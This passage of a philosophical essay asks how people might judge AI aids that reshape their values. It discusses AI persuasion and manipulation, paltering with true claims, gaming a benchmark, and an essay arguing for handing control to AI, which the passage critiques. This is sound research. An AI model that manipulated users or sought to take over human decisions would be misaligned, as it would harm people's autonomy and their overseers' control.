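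Some philosophers reply that we can learn from other people. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though no one can describe it. It would be reasonable to look. Similarly, a deliberator could ask people who had spent ten years with an AI tutor whether they were glad they had. But the deliberator would want to know whether the tutor had made them better judges. They would answer by the standards they had learned from the tutor, so they would be just as enthusiastic if it had mainly taught them to admire it.

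Sarah Moss points out another limit on what we can learn from others. Suppose that half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline pain relief do. A woman who might decline it does not know that her chance is 50 percent. To rely on other people's experience, she has to rule out belonging to a group with different results. The first people to spend decades using a new aid would have no earlier group to consult.

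Richard Pettigrew suggests combining the values of a person's past, present and possible future selves, giving each some weight. Paul objects that this treats one's future self like a stranger. Deliberators would also have to decide how much weight to give each self. If they gave more to the later self because it was wiser, they would be assuming that the change had made it wiser. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (Sebo and Paul 2019) discusses, among other options, using only the preferences one has before the change. That would favor whatever mistakes the deliberators began with.

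Paul's own solution, according to Bykvist's (2015) review of her book *Transformative Experience*, is that such a choice can be rational if the person values discovering what the new life is like, whether or not it turns out to be pleasant. *Choosing to be changed* objects that this leaves out moral reasons and the person's existing sense of who they are. The objection is especially serious for deliberators, because curiosity, even if it is a good enough reason to become a vampire, is a poor reason to alter a mind whose conclusions will settle what happens to everyone else.

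Help may also transform someone without presenting them with a large decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives love as an example. Smiling at a new acquaintance isn't transformative, nor is having coffee or a later dinner with them, but decades on the couple may have become people they could not have imagined being. A deliberator could similarly have good reasons for each conversation with an adviser and be transformed without having considered the change as a whole.

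In 2009, Yudkowsky described another danger of direct enhancement. Evolution shaped each part of the brain to work with the other parts as they are, so enlarging one may upset the balance among them. He gives the example of people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, who are unusually sociable and talkative but struggle with arithmetic and shapes. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that some of these traits arise because the front of the brain is normal in size while the back is smaller, so signals from the front dominate. Yudkowsky also notes that a slight chemical imbalance can cause psychosis. A brain that tolerated one modification might not tolerate a sixth. Someone could test each modification on a copy of themselves first, but some forms of madness might take a long time to appear, and a gradual shift in the copy's goals might go unnoticed.

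The conclusion that strong help faces "the same problem" as direct enhancement is therefore too simple. A debate or a course in ethics changes a brain through ordinary learning, which is much less likely to make it malfunction than rebuilding part of it. But the goals of people who rely on debates and courses could still change too gradually for them to notice. These people may also encounter inputs unlike those human judgment developed with, and if Dai was right in 2018, their judgment would then become unreliable.

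### Slow change without competition

In 2021 Christiano described a way for people to change safely without a wise judge to approve each step. AI systems would earn money, fight wars and keep their owners safe, while the owners took their time deciding what they wanted. How well the owners competed would then not affect what they came to value. Christiano accepts that people could make themselves much smarter but thinks they should do so slowly. In his view, the moral changes we know and trust best come from people talking, gradually refining their norms, making small changes to their nature and raising new generations. People can change what they dislike about themselves bit by bit, and delegate to an AI only when they trust its judgment more than their own.

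Christiano's scheme has no complete answer to persuasion. Other people are an important source of correction, but they can also manipulate us. If Alice and Bob deliberate together, each has a reason to choose carefully what the other hears. Each also has a reason to become smarter quickly to avoid being outmaneuvered, which defeats the purpose of going slowly. Christiano was not sure there was a clean solution. Alice and Bob could agree not to manipulate each other, but someone would have to define manipulation. They could deliberate separately for a long time, but then they would not learn from each other, and one of them might return with hostile intentions. A reader added that small groups whose members trusted one another might still deliberate well but be unable to share their insights with outsiders.

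Christiano acknowledged that competition also does some good. At present, a community with terrible habits of reasoning tends to lose influence to others. If it were protected from competition, it could keep its resources and go on reasoning badly. Dai thought this might be a much larger problem than Christiano allowed. Good habits of reasoning may have spread largely because societies that adopted them could conquer or outproduce the rest. People also use beliefs to signal things about themselves, so standards of argument might drift like fashions in clothing if nothing penalized bad ones.

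Dai guessed that bad deliberation would probably lose humanity more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10 percent from mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10 percent from harder ones. Neither had a method for estimating these figures, but they had a specific disagreement about how often people recover from bad ideas. Christiano saw little evidence that bad ideas cause societies to decline permanently. Dai replied that nobody could have direct evidence of permanence, and he pointed to people around him whose reasoning had recently become worse. History is of limited use here because no society has ever been fully protected from its rivals.

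### A hundred approvals

Deliberators who approve their own changes have to be right many times in a row. In the earlier example, a 1 percent risk of a ruinous mistake at each approval left about 37 percent of deliberators sound after a hundred approvals. The table compares that case with three others, and the risks in all four are invented.

| Risk at each approval | Still sound after 100 | Still sound after 1,000 |
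|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each time | 90% | 90% |
| The same, but never falls below 0.1% | 84% | 34% |
| Always 1%, but people notice and undo nine mistakes in ten | 90% | 37% |

In the second case, the risks are 0.01, then 0.01 × 0.9, then 0.01 × 0.9², and so on. Their sum never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 0.1, so about 90 percent of deliberators stay sound forever. If each approval cut the risk by only 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the sum would approach 1, and the share who stayed sound would eventually fall to about 37 percent.

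The second case assumes that each change makes people better at judging the next one, which greater ability does not guarantee. If the risk rose by a tenth at each approval, only about 18 percent of deliberators would still be sound after 30 approvals. The second case also assumes that people can notice errors. They learn to approve more wisely mainly by finding out which earlier approvals were mistakes, so someone who never discovers their mistakes has no reason to change how they choose.

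The third case is a simple version of Dai's worry. Help might remove most of the risk but leave a few flaws that no available aid can fix. A remaining risk of one in a thousand per approval would ruin few deliberators over a hundred approvals, but most of them over a thousand.

The fourth case is more encouraging because judgment doesn't have to improve at all. It does as well as the second case over a hundred approvals because people catch and reverse most of their mistakes. Ord relies on something like this when he expects any traps in a long reflection to develop slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them. He is also wary of organizing the reflection too formally, since a fixed procedure might be a trap. Dai saw no way to ensure that the early stages would not go wrong, and worried that people might end the process too soon out of collective overconfidence. Ord would therefore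 make humanity safe first and reflect afterward, whereas Dai thinks we cannot be fully safe until we have corrected most of our flaws.

Going slowly does not by itself change the figures in the table, because they depend on the number of approvals, not the number of years. Dividing a large change into small ones makes little difference either, since one change with a 10 percent risk leaves 90 percent of deliberators sound, and ten changes with a 1 percent risk each also leave about 90 percent. Slow, small changes are safer only if they make mistakes easier to notice or undo. This is plausible when a community argues over a reform for thirty years, but less so when one person slowly gets used to an adviser's way of thinking.

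### Whether powerful AI makes the outcome worse

Christiano and Dai had discussed some of this earlier in an exchange about how to build AI that defers to people. Christiano doubted that people with access to powerful AI would reach worse conclusions in the end than people without it. He compared such an AI to an employee who was bad at philosophy but thought a hundred times faster than his employer. The employee could still understand, he argued, that philosophical questions were for the employer to decide. Dai asked how someone bad at philosophy would recognize a new philosophical question.

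Dai then described a situation the employer might face. Your AI receives a proposal to merge with another AI system and share resources. It finds no obvious flaw, but it cannot tell whether the merged system would preserve your real values, so it asks you. According to the proposal, every second of delay weakens your bargaining position. Your AI also advises you not to read the arguments yourself, because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might take over your mind. You are supposed to make the decision, but you have no time to think it through and cannot safely read the arguments.

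Christiano said he had not thought about bargaining in this way, though he still did not expect it to be a major disadvantage. He suggested that people could answer many such questions in advance, while training the AI, if it could learn well enough from their answers. This would relieve the time pressure, but only for questions similar to the ones they had answered.

Part of Dai's example supports Christiano's later proposal, because competition creates the deadline. If AI systems could keep deliberators safe from rivals, the deliberators could leave the proposal in the example unanswered for a century. But more time would not make the arguments safe to read. Dai also worried that great power would distort people's reasoning. Someone who could act as a god in a world of their own choosing might never discover that their philosophy was wrong, because no one there could tell them.

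It matters whether people want the AI to help them understand their choices or only to carry them out. An AI that understands people well enough to help them think is probably also good at persuading them. Ord's narrow tools avoid this problem, since a theorem prover needs no model of its user. But they can't help with much of what Dai thinks is wrong with us.

### Handing the decision to another judge

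If deliberators are too flawed to approve changes to themselves, they might leave moral decisions to a better judge. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, defends this option in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, an essay written while a visiting scholar at Forethought. On this view, future AI systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people, so they should make most high-stakes decisions and keep revising their values through reflection instead of preserving ours.

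The transfer would come only after people had strong evidence that the AI systems had no hidden aims. The systems would also have to be excellent at philosophy and hold fairly stable preferences that they were willing to change for good reasons. Before the transfer, they would prove themselves on less important work, such as running a company, and then advise people on major decisions for a time.

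Bentham's Bulldog thinks that advice alone would not be enough, partly because people would ignore the parts they disliked. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. If an AI told us that the suffering of wild animals was a huge moral problem, most of us would probably do nothing. This is almost the opposite of the fear that advisers would be too persuasive, but both could be true, since people can easily change their stated opinions without changing their behavior much. But the objection applies mainly to the general public, because deliberators whose conclusions an AI would carry out would need little willpower to act on them.

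The essay compares giving people a veto over a wiser AI to letting an amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. We know that Carlsen is the better player because he wins, and he and the amateur agree on what counts as winning. To check whether an AI is good at philosophy, Bentham's Bulldog suggests tests and surveys of professional philosophers. But philosophers would mark the tests by present human standards, and the third premise is that we cannot rely on those standards. An AI that was better at persuading philosophers than at philosophy might do well in the surveys.

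Bentham's Bulldog also asks how we would know that an AI's conclusions were objectively valuable and not just things it happened to favor. The proposed answer is to ask the AI, once we are confident of its philosophical ability. Whether that works depends on how we became confident.

Handing over would reduce the number of approvals people have to make themselves. If they had an 80 percent chance of choosing the right AI, and it made no ruinous mistakes afterward, they would do much better than someone who made a hundred approvals, each with a 1 percent risk of a ruinous mistake. But the AI is supposed to keep revising its own values, so it will have to approve changes to itself by its current standards. The AI would then face the bootstrapping problem, and its human creators might be unable to tell how well it was handling the problem.

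Bentham's Bulldog would prefer an early transfer of control to be reversible through a legal process. This safeguard is valuable only if people can still recognize when to use it, and after fifty years without making important moral decisions, they might be badly out of practice. The essay also suggests requiring AI systems from several companies to agree on a plan. That would make it harder for one company to secretly build its own interests into the plan, though systems trained on much the same text might share the same mistakes.

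It isn't obvious that keeping people in charge would be safer. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. Whether it would be safer depends on how good people are at selecting a wise AI, and so far they have had little practice at choosing a judge whose reasoning they cannot follow.

### Ordinary life changes people too

A commenter on Yudkowsky's warning about brain enhancement objected that people's goals already shift throughout their lives, and that nobody minds much because the change looks like an improvement by their new goals. Others replied that learning new values as people naturally do is very different from, say, deleting one's capacity for empathy. But the objection still counts against the second premise. Nobody approved their own upbringing in advance, and no wise authority approved the end of dueling or the spread of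 literacy, yet we rely on the standards these changes gave us.

Refusing help would not preserve those standards either. Bentham's Bulldog argues that values will change dramatically over long periods unless someone locks them in, and asks us to imagine the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society. Deliberators therefore have to compare the changes an aid would cause with those that would happen without it. The differences that matter most are how fast people change and who controls the process.

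Ordinary culture usually takes generations to transform people's standards. Grandparents who remember the old standards live alongside grandchildren who take the new ones for granted, and each can tell the other what they are missing. An AI tutor might produce as large a change in a few years. Its users would all change together, leaving nobody to speak for the old standards.

Control over culture has also been widely shared. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested that moral progress came from ideas spreading gradually among people with different blind spots, who pointed out one another's errors. If we let AI do much of our thinking, a few systems that produce vast amounts of similar text could dominate that exchange.

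Diversity does not guarantee a good result. Suppose ten communities use ten different aids, each with a 10 percent chance of going badly wrong. On average one community will go wrong, the same as if all ten had used a single aid with that risk. The advantage of diversity is that the other nine will probably still be sound and may be able to correct the one that went wrong. But if that community has become very persuasive, it may convert the others first. Christiano could not fully solve this problem for Alice and Bob.

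The same commenter admitted that a slow process with many participants is only one process among others, and might arrive at values we would reject on better reflection. He suggested not pursuing any set of values too single-mindedly, and starting with changes that almost nobody considers wrong, such as ending poverty. This would limit the harm from our mistakes without improving our judgment.

Dai bases his hope on the progress humanity has "seemingly, mysteriously" made over a very long time. He would preserve the conditions that allowed it and give no one the power to end it permanently. But nobody is sure what those conditions were. Another commenter credited mostly technology, because machines made it easier to do without slaves and cameras made it riskier for public figures to behave badly. If that is right, progress might stop when the incentives change, no matter how long people reflect.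 If progress came instead from argument among people with different blind spots, a shared AI adviser could weaken the process it was meant to help.

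## Criteria for permissible assistance

Deliberators' standards of judgment would change even if they refused all help, so they need some way to decide which aids to accept. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts about AI alignment, says that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. A rule for accepting aids can fail in the same two ways, by letting in an aid that corrupts the deliberators or by keeping out one that would have taught them something.

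Eight criteria seem worth considering. Two depend on the deliberator's own approval, and the other six on tests that other people could run.

### Approval before and after

Requiring prior endorsement rules out secret influence, since nobody can approve what they don't know about. It would also have protected Carlsmith's altruist, who considered the novel brainwashing before reading it. The advantage of later endorsement is that people know by then what the change is like.

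Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared mathematical versions of prior and later endorsement in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, each state of mind θ has its own scoring rule, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times. Prior endorsement roughly corresponds to scoring everything the AI does by the person's initial rule, and later endorsement to scoring it all by their final rule.

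In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, and a single exposure makes him a believer. Each exposure scores −100 by his original rule and +100 by a believer's rule, so three exposures total −300 for the original Bob and +300 for the final one. Even if Bob scores each exposure by the rule he holds at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100, or 100. An AI that maximized the final Bob's approval would convert him at once, and Carroll and colleagues describe this criterion as giving "carte blanche" for influence.

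AI companies already use something like later endorsement when they train assistants on people's ratings of finished replies. They often first train a preference model to predict which replies raters will like. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it still sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

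Requiring prior endorsement would protect Bob from conversion, but only because he starts with sensible views. If he already believed the conspiracy theories, an AI that followed his starting preferences would keep him a believer and draw him back whenever he began to doubt. People could also endorse something they would later hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him dislike it. An AI that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

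A stricter rule would let the AI influence a person only in ways that no possible version of that person would rate as worse than the AI doing nothing. The two Bobs disagree so completely that an AI following this rule could not act at all. Carroll and colleagues examined eight rules and concluded that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

We also cannot tell from the scores whether a change was good. Suppose that Bob hates seeing evidence against his prejudices but would be glad to have seen it once he had given them up. The scores could be exactly the same as before, yet most of us would want him to see the evidence. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by describing different situations with the same mathematical structure. To tell such cases apart, we need to know how the change happened as well as who approved of it.

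Deliberators can partly avoid these problems by approving methods instead of conclusions. Someone may not know whether they would approve of becoming a pacifist, but they can agree in advance to hear the best arguments on both sides from advisers who do not lie, and then to think for a month. This makes prior endorsement more useful if they have judged the method correctly.

### Taking the aid away, or changing it

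*How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, a paper from DemocracyNext, recommends the removal test for technology in citizens' assemblies, but notes that hardly anyone has run it on most of these tools, so designers have to guess. The paper suggests that participants lose almost nothing when transcription or translation is automated, and lose some practice when a machine writes the first draft of a summary. It also suggests that letting a machine make sense of the discussion for them defeats the purpose of deliberating.

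Failing the removal test is not always a reason to refuse an aid. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who has satellite navigation but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without becoming less empowered. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those judgments. Deliberators clearly need their ability to assess arguments for these purposes.

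The DemocracyNext paper leaves one hard case open. Suppose an AI helps an assembly reach a measurably better recommendation, and the members understand why it is better but could not have produced it themselves. A deliberator has more reason than an assembly to accept such help, because assemblies also exist to give citizens practice. But the deliberator would have to retain that understanding without the AI and be able to recognize a bad recommendation the next time.

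A stability test changes the aid instead of removing it. Researchers can vary the order of the material or give randomly chosen groups different advisers. Suppose 80 percent of the people with adviser A accept a moral claim, compared with 30 percent of an equally large group with adviser B. If the claim is true, 20 percent of A's group and 70 percent of B's are wrong, or 45 percent overall. If it is false, 55 percent overall are wrong. Researchers can therefore conclude that at least 45 percent of these people are mistaken without knowing whether the claim is true, provided it is either true or false.

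Passing the test is less informative, because all the advisers may share a fault and the same prejudice may survive every ordering. Instability can also be harmless. People who take a probability course before reading about a complicated court case will probably understand the evidence better than people who take it afterwards, so a difference in their conclusions is no reason to distrust the course or the account of the case.

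### Arguing for something false

Another test is whether an adviser can persuade people of a false view as easily as a true one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

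The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, it lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 when it argued in favor, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o did about as well in both directions. In these two experiments, participants also thought that the AI arguing for the conspiracy made better arguments and told them more that was new. (Across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the AI did as instructed, the AI arguing against the conspiracy got slightly better ratings.)

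Large changes of mind did happen more often when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, the AI moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, and only 7 percent when it argued for it. If a deliberator initially thought such an adviser equally likely to be right or wrong, a shift this large would have a likelihood ratio of about 16/7, or 2.3, and would justify roughly 70 percent confidence in the adviser's conclusion. Smaller shifts would be little or no evidence.

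Instructions made a considerable difference. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in the theories by just 4.6 points when promoting them but still lowered belief by 11.0 when arguing against them. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. The fourth experiment allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

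This criterion distinguishes aids that might otherwise look alike. But a model can refuse to argue for a falsehood only if it can tell that the claim is false, and on an open moral question it may be no better at this than the deliberator. Researchers could still test the aid by having it argue for a moral claim with some people and against it with others. The claim and its denial cannot both be true, so if the aid persuades people equally often of each, its success is no evidence for either. If it does better on one side, that side may be right, or the listeners may share a bias toward it.

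### Inspecting the reasoning and undoing the change

People can sometimes check an aid directly by examining its reasoning. A theorem prover can supply a proof that an independent program or a patient person can verify line by line. Most advice is harder to inspect. In the first three experiments by Costello and colleagues, the AI made about 35 claims per conversation. Someone who spent ten minutes on each claim would need almost six hours to check a single conversation.

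Inspection catches false premises and bad inferences but easily misses omissions. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, Costello and colleagues found that belief in the theories still rose by an average of 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. They call this use of true statements to mislead "paltering", and checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal it. An AI's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its advice, in which case checking them shows only that the conclusion could be defended.

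Reversibility matters most when the other checks fail. Costello and colleagues ended their pro-conspiracy conversations by telling participants that the AI had misled them and having a second AI correct its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, more than the original conversations had raised it. This is encouraging, but the participants had held their new opinions for only minutes, and the researchers knew which claims to correct. A deliberator who had built ten years of conclusions on a bad argument would be much harder to correct.

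The correction also left people 5.8 points below where they had started, so it moved them to a new view instead of restoring their original one. This was probably an improvement for a conspiracy theory, but on a moral question, undoing one act of persuasion with another could leave someone with an opinion they would never have reached alone. Some of the effects that need undoing may also go unnoticed. In an exploratory analysis, arguing for one conspiracy theory raised belief in others that the AI had not discussed.

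Simulated deliberators could do better by saving a copy of themselves before the change. But the restored copy would not know what the changed person had learned, and might make the same choice again. The changed person would also have to agree to the restoration, or someone else would have to impose it.

### Comparing AI influence with deliberation among people

The last criterion compares people who used an aid with people who deliberated without it. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) turns this idea into a benchmark. Its standard is the deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens on policy proposals and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and take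 the survey again.

A deliberative poll is supposed to show what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Hewitt and colleagues see three advantages in using it to judge AI: people can agree that the process is fair without agreeing on where opinion should move, participants usually learn something, and they seem to change their minds mainly because of reasons they accept.

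The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half of the topics concerned how AI chatbots should behave, and the rest were political, including taxes, benefits, energy and voting. They then recruited 4,088 people in the United States and assigned each person one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, while a control group talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. Nobody asked the models to persuade, and the only hidden instruction in the policy discussions was not to reveal the model's name or maker.

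These discussions lasted ten minutes on average. Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals, counting moves in either direction. About 44 percent of people said the conversation had changed their views.

Hewitt and colleagues compared each proposal's average change in support after the AI conversations with its average change in the earlier poll, in which people deliberated together. Proposals that gained more support in the poll also tended to gain more after the AI conversations, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no detectable association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), which suggests that discussing the topic mattered, not just using a chatbot. However, the control group was only a third as large, so an association there would have been harder to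 detect.

In the polls, people's ratings moved closer together, and their standard deviation fell by 0.13. After the AI conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot ones. This rise was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07), so talking to an AI may not have pushed people apart, though it does not seem to have brought them together either. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and was almost unchanged after the AI conversations.

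An average doesn't show whether people's opinions have moved closer together or further apart. Suppose two people rate a proposal 4 and 6. Their average rises from 5 to 6 if deliberation moves both to 6, and also if an AI moves them to 4 and 8. But in the first case they now agree, and in the second they are twice as far apart as before. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models flattered people more than political opponents would have, though they did not test this. It may also matter that members of a discussion group hear the same arguments, while each AI conversation follows one person's questions.

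The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although participants rated some much more highly than others. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, but were less impressed by GPT-5. How much people like an adviser may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them. The similarity also satisfies the stability test, but Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier evidence that different models tend to share the same political biases.

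They warn against training models to score well on the benchmark. An AI may move opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll by quite different means, and some kinds of influence might be better than deliberative polling. A developer who trained for a high score could produce a model that pushes users toward the poll result on each proposal by whatever means work. Deliberators would face a milder version of this problem if they tried a hundred advisers and kept the one with the highest score.

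### Whether a human process can be the standard

If Dai is right about human flaws, everyone in a deliberative poll is flawed. If an AI moved opinion in the same direction as the poll did, that would show that it influences people much as they influence one another, but not that it helps them find the truth. The agreement is even less reassuring if the AI learned from human writing that contains the same mistakes.

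Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several limits of this kind. Experts have to select the briefing materials, and no selection is completely neutral. Deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and people in other traditions might disagree about which influence is desirable. All the data are American. The polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out many questions, including some on immigration, because the relevant facts had changed within a few years. A benchmark for deliberators who expected to work for centuries would have to be updated constantly, and someone would have to decide whose deliberation to use.

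A correct adviser could also score badly. If a society had a prejudice that ordinary discussion tended to reinforce, an adviser that weakened it would move opinion in the opposite direction from the poll. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences one by one rather than automatically penalizing the model for them. They would be especially worried by differences that benefited the company behind the model.

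It seems right to use ordinary human deliberation as a standard for spotting problems. A large departure from it is a reason to stop and find out what happened, while a close match only means that one warning sign is missing. Human deliberation is not especially reliable, but we know a good deal about how it fails, and people can often spot a biased briefing or a domineering speaker. We know far less about what happens when millions of people talk to the same few AI systems for decades.

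People would still be involved if the human standard were replaced with something better, because someone would have to choose the replacement. But researchers could test the human standard by holding deliberative polls on factual questions and checking whether people moved toward the right answers. If they usually did, this would be some reason to trust deliberation on other questions. How much it should count on questions of value would depend on whether the same habits of mind lead to good answers there.

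### Five aids

The table applies the eight criteria to an encyclopedia, a theorem prover, a pair of debating AIs, a Socratic tutor and a personal adviser that remembers years of conversation. The entries are rough judgments, and individual products could do better or worse.

| Criterion | Encyclopedia | Theorem prover | Debating AIs | Socratic tutor | Personal adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior endorsement | Easy | Easy | Possible for the method | Possible for the method | Hard, since the effects are unclear |
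| Later endorsement | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Very likely |
| Removal test | Pass | Mostly pass | Unknown | Pass if it teaches well | Probably fail |
| Stability | Mostly pass | Pass | Partial | Doubtful | Hard to test |
| Resistance to false views | Mostly pass | Pass if the premises are true | Partial | Unknown | Doubtful |
| Inspection | Mostly pass | Pass | Partial | Partial | Probably fail |
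| Reversibility | Mostly pass | Pass | Mostly pass | Doubtful | Probably fail |
| Comparison with unassisted people | Easy to run | Easy to run | Easy on factual questions | Slow | Very slow |

Later endorsement is almost useless for choosing among these aids, since people would probably be pleased with all of them. The theorem prover passes the most criteria, but someone who chose aids only by that count would always use it and might never do more than make their existing views consistent.

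The debating AIs only partly meet the criterion on false views, because human judges still made many mistakes in the experiments. They also only partly meet the criterion on inspection, because people can read everything the debaters wrote but not the arguments that both left out.

Assistance can fail a criterion for innocent reasons. The Socratic tutor does poorly on reversibility because good teaching is meant to last. Its stability is doubtful because another tutor would ask different questions. Deliberators could check the tutor's choice of questions by recording them and having critics look for patterns, such as always bringing up strangers and never family.

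The personal adviser is the hardest to assess. Its memory lets it notice that a deliberator is contradicting what they said three years ago, but also lets it learn which arguments work on them. Since nobody else has had the same conversations, the deliberator has no natural comparison group. A partial solution is to ask a copy of the adviser without the memory the same question. If the answers differ, the deliberator can ask which memories made the difference. The adviser may have remembered a promise that bears on the question, or it may have learned what this person likes to hear.

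An aid may be acceptable if its reasoning is hidden but people can easily undo its effects, or if its effects are lasting but people could examine every step that led to them. If people can neither inspect the reasoning nor undo the effects, as is probably true of the adviser, they may not notice a mistake until it is too late to correct.

### Admitting aids in stages

Since no criterion is reliable alone, deliberators could combine them by admitting aids gradually.

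1. Record what the deliberators believe, whom they trust and which arguments convince them, including on subjects that the aids will not cover.
2. Begin with aids whose results people can check, such as encyclopedias and theorem provers.
3. Offer each stronger aid to a randomly chosen group, and keep another group that never uses AI help.
4. After several years, withdraw the aid for a while, repeat the earlier measurements, and have the groups explain their disagreements to each other.
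5. Extend the aid to more people only if it has done well, and take no irreversible step on conclusions that depend on it until the groups have had time to find its faults.

The third group in this scheme would stay at the previous stage, so that comparing it with the people who move on would isolate the effect of the newest aid. It could not replace the group that never uses AI, because small effects can accumulate across stages. If each of ten aids made people 3 percentage points more likely to accept some dubious principle, each comparison with the previous stage would show a difference of only 3 points, but people who had used all ten aids would be 30 points more likely to accept the principle than people who had used none.

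The groups would have to be large. If about half the people in two groups of 100 accept a principle, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points between the groups. With 1,000 people in each, chance could still easily produce a difference of about 4 points, so the comparison could not reliably detect a shift of 3. Simulated deliberators could allow a much cleaner comparison, because copies of one person could start out identical and differ only in the help they received. But every copy would share that person's blind spots, and creating people to serve as a control group raises a moral question.

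Keeping living people unassisted for decades would also be difficult. They would need books and conversation to deliberate well, but many books would soon contain ideas that came from AI. Some people would use the aids secretly, as participants in the programming study did after a few minutes. Others would ask to leave, and those who remained might be unusually suspicious of change. After a few generations, ordinary culture would also have changed the unassisted group's standards.

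Members of the group without the aids might reasonably complain that they were giving up good tutors and advice for everyone else's benefit. The arrangement would be easier to defend if they had volunteered, but volunteers would be less like the people using the aids. Organizers could recruit people willing to join either group and assign them at random, though people could still leave later.

Delay also does harm. Ten aids, each tested for ten years, would take a century if deliberators tried them one after another. Ord thinks humanity has time to wait far longer than that once it is safe. But in the meantime people and animals would go on suffering from problems that better advice might have solved, and those who died could not be helped later. A practical version of the scheme would have to let deliberators act on urgent problems while keeping as many later options open as possible.

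Somebody must also decide, by their own standards of judgment, what counts as doing well at each stage, so the scheme does not solve the bootstrapping problem. Its main benefit is that some people who have not undergone a change can still question those who have.

The unassisted group may also be wrong. Suppose that after thirty years, most people with AI tutors conclude that the suffering of insects matters a great deal, while most people without them still think it hardly matters. The tutors evidently made a difference, but the comparison cannot show whether they revealed a neglected moral truth or spread a mistake. Carroll and colleagues make the related objection that judging people by the preferences they would have had without AI gives up the chance for AI to help them improve on those preferences. If Fred would never have heard of artificial intelligence without assistance, his unassisted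 views on how to build it safely should not override the views he holds after learning about it.

The unassisted group should therefore have the right to demand explanations and delay decisions, but probably not a permanent veto. The length of the delay is hard to set, because a group that can block a conclusion indefinitely could make its own errors permanent. But if its objections expire after fifty years, people whom an aid has made confidently wrong could get their way just by waiting.
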